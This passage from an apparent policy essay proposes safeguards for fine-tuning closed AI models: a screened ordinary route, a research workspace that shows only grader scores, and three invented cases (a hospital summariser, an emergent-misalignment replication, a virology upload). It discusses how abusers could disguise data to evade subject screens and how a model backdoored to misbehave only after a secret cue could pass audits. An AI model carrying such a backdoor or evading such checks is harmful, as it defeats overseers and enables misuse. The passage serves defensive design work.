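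Researchers would remember what they read in the workspace, so if a fine-tuned model explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the harm would be done as soon as the wrong person saw the answer. For the most dangerous subjects, the workspace would send the answers to an automatic grader and show the researcher only the scores. Someone testing 330 harmful requests might learn that the model complied with 212 of them and gave accurate help in 40, without seeing any of the answers. Automatic graders make mistakes, so a cleared specialist at the provider would check a sample of the answers.

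The research route might need few staff. If a provider received 200 applications a year and spent six hours on each, the reviews would take 1,200 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Secure computing and specialist help would cost more than the reviews.

### Three requests

Three invented requests show how the design would work.

| | Hospital's note summariser | Replication with insecure code | Virology data from an unknown account |
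|---|---|---|---|
| May the applicant train? | Yes | Yes | Not before verification |
| May they use the model outside? | Yes, after an audit | No | No |
| Who decides? | Automatic checks, with a person for an audit flag | A research reviewer, with an outside panel for appeals | A biosecurity specialist and a second reviewer |
| What does the provider log? | Scores, audit results and a code that identifies the file, but no patient text | The plan, data, settings, random seeds and all queries | The reason for the hold, the file's code, and links to similar attempts |
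| What does the provider tell the applicant? | Failed categories and the affected lines | The conditions, the training method, reasons for any refusal, and a date for the decision | That the subject requires verification, how to apply, and how to appeal |

#### The hospital

A hospital wants to fine-tune a model to summarize doctors' notes. It chooses a base model from the ordinary route and uploads 8,000 notes paired with summaries. Hundreds of the notes mention overdoses, assaults or self-harm, so a classifier that checks each example separately flags many of them. A larger model then reviews the flagged examples and clears them because the summaries record injuries without explaining how to cause them. The job goes ahead without any of the provider's staff reading patients' notes.

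The file is harmless, but training on it could still weaken the model's refusals. The audit therefore compares how the original and tuned models respond to the same harmful requests. If the tuned model refuses less often, the provider can offer to add safety examples and train it again. The hospital gets detailed error messages because it needs them to fix its file. An abuser could learn from such messages too, but on this route they could gain at most a model that the provider has already judged tolerable without safeguards.

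The design would not catch a medical error. A summariser that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy could pass every test for harmful content. The hospital has to test the accuracy of the summaries itself, ideally by having doctors compare them with the full notes.

#### The replication

A university group wants to find out whether emergent misalignment occurs in a newer closed model. It plans to train the model on three data sets: insecure code, secure code, and insecure code that the user in the training example has asked for. Using five random seeds for each data set makes 15 jobs. At $120 per job, the average in Egler and colleagues' study, training would cost $1,800.

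A reviewer confirms who the researchers are and approves all 15 jobs together, so that a data screen can't block only some of them. The audit will probably flag some of the finished models. Since the plan predicted misbehaviour, the reviewer checks only for seriously dangerous behaviour that the plan did not mention.

The group can read most of the answers, because an offensive opinion about history doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It can publish examples after the provider has checked them. The provider also keeps the tuned models so that another team can later apply for access and test them with a better audit. The provider would then have to keep the base model available too, at least to approved researchers, after it retires the public version.

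The design is weaker if the researchers are studying the provider's own failures. A reviewer at the provider could delay an embarrassing project or demand so many changes that the researchers give up. An outside appeals panel would help only if it could overrule the provider and decide quickly. The workspace also limits what the researchers can learn, since a model may behave differently when it has real tools and users.

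#### The virology file

A new account with no institutional affiliation might upload 2,000 questions and answers about laboratory work with viruses. None of the text is violent, and a general content classifier would flag nothing. The user could be a vaccine researcher, a student, or someone who wants to cause an outbreak. A screen that recognises the subject would put the fine-tuning job on hold before training starts.

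Even if the base model has passed an adversarial fine-tuning test, an applicant's further training could make it dangerous, because the test shows only what the developer's own team achieved with its own data. METR notes that OpenAI's study did not consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and releases the result. An unusual private data set could have a similar effect, even on a small budget.

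The provider tells the applicant which subject caused the hold but not which lines, because a list of lines would help an abuser disguise the file. If the applicant works at a university laboratory with biosafety approval, the provider moves the job to the research route, where the specialist decides which answers the applicant may read and which the workspace returns only as scores. If the applicant never replies, the provider deletes the file after a fixed period but keeps enough information to recognise a similar upload from another account.

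The approval process may never accept an honest student who has no university affiliation, yet it might accept a dishonest scientist with good credentials. A rejected applicant can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same evening and train it on the same file. The hold then prevents only the extra harm that the closed model would have made possible, which may be close to nothing for a base model on the ordinary route.

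### Where the separation breaks down

An abuser could avoid the virology screen by submitting data that looks like the hospital's. If the model misbehaved only after a secret cue, the audit might miss the misbehavior, and the abuser would get permission to use the model outside. The last protection on the ordinary route is therefore the choice of base model. A provider that added a frontier model to that route to please customers would remove this protection, while all the other checks looked the same.

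The research route depends on the workspace being properly closed. In the calculation above, if a configuration mistake raised $c$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the highest acceptable chance of abuse would fall from 9% to 0.2%. Projects that the provider had approved under the old figure would then be far too risky. It would have to tell the researchers why and stop their projects until it had fixed the mistake.

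The provider may also have little commercial reason to run the research route well. Hospitals pay for a model they will use every day, while a replication brings in $1,800 and may lead to bad publicity. The provider could make neglect easier to notice by publishing how many research applications it receives, how long it takes to decide, and how often the panel overrules it.
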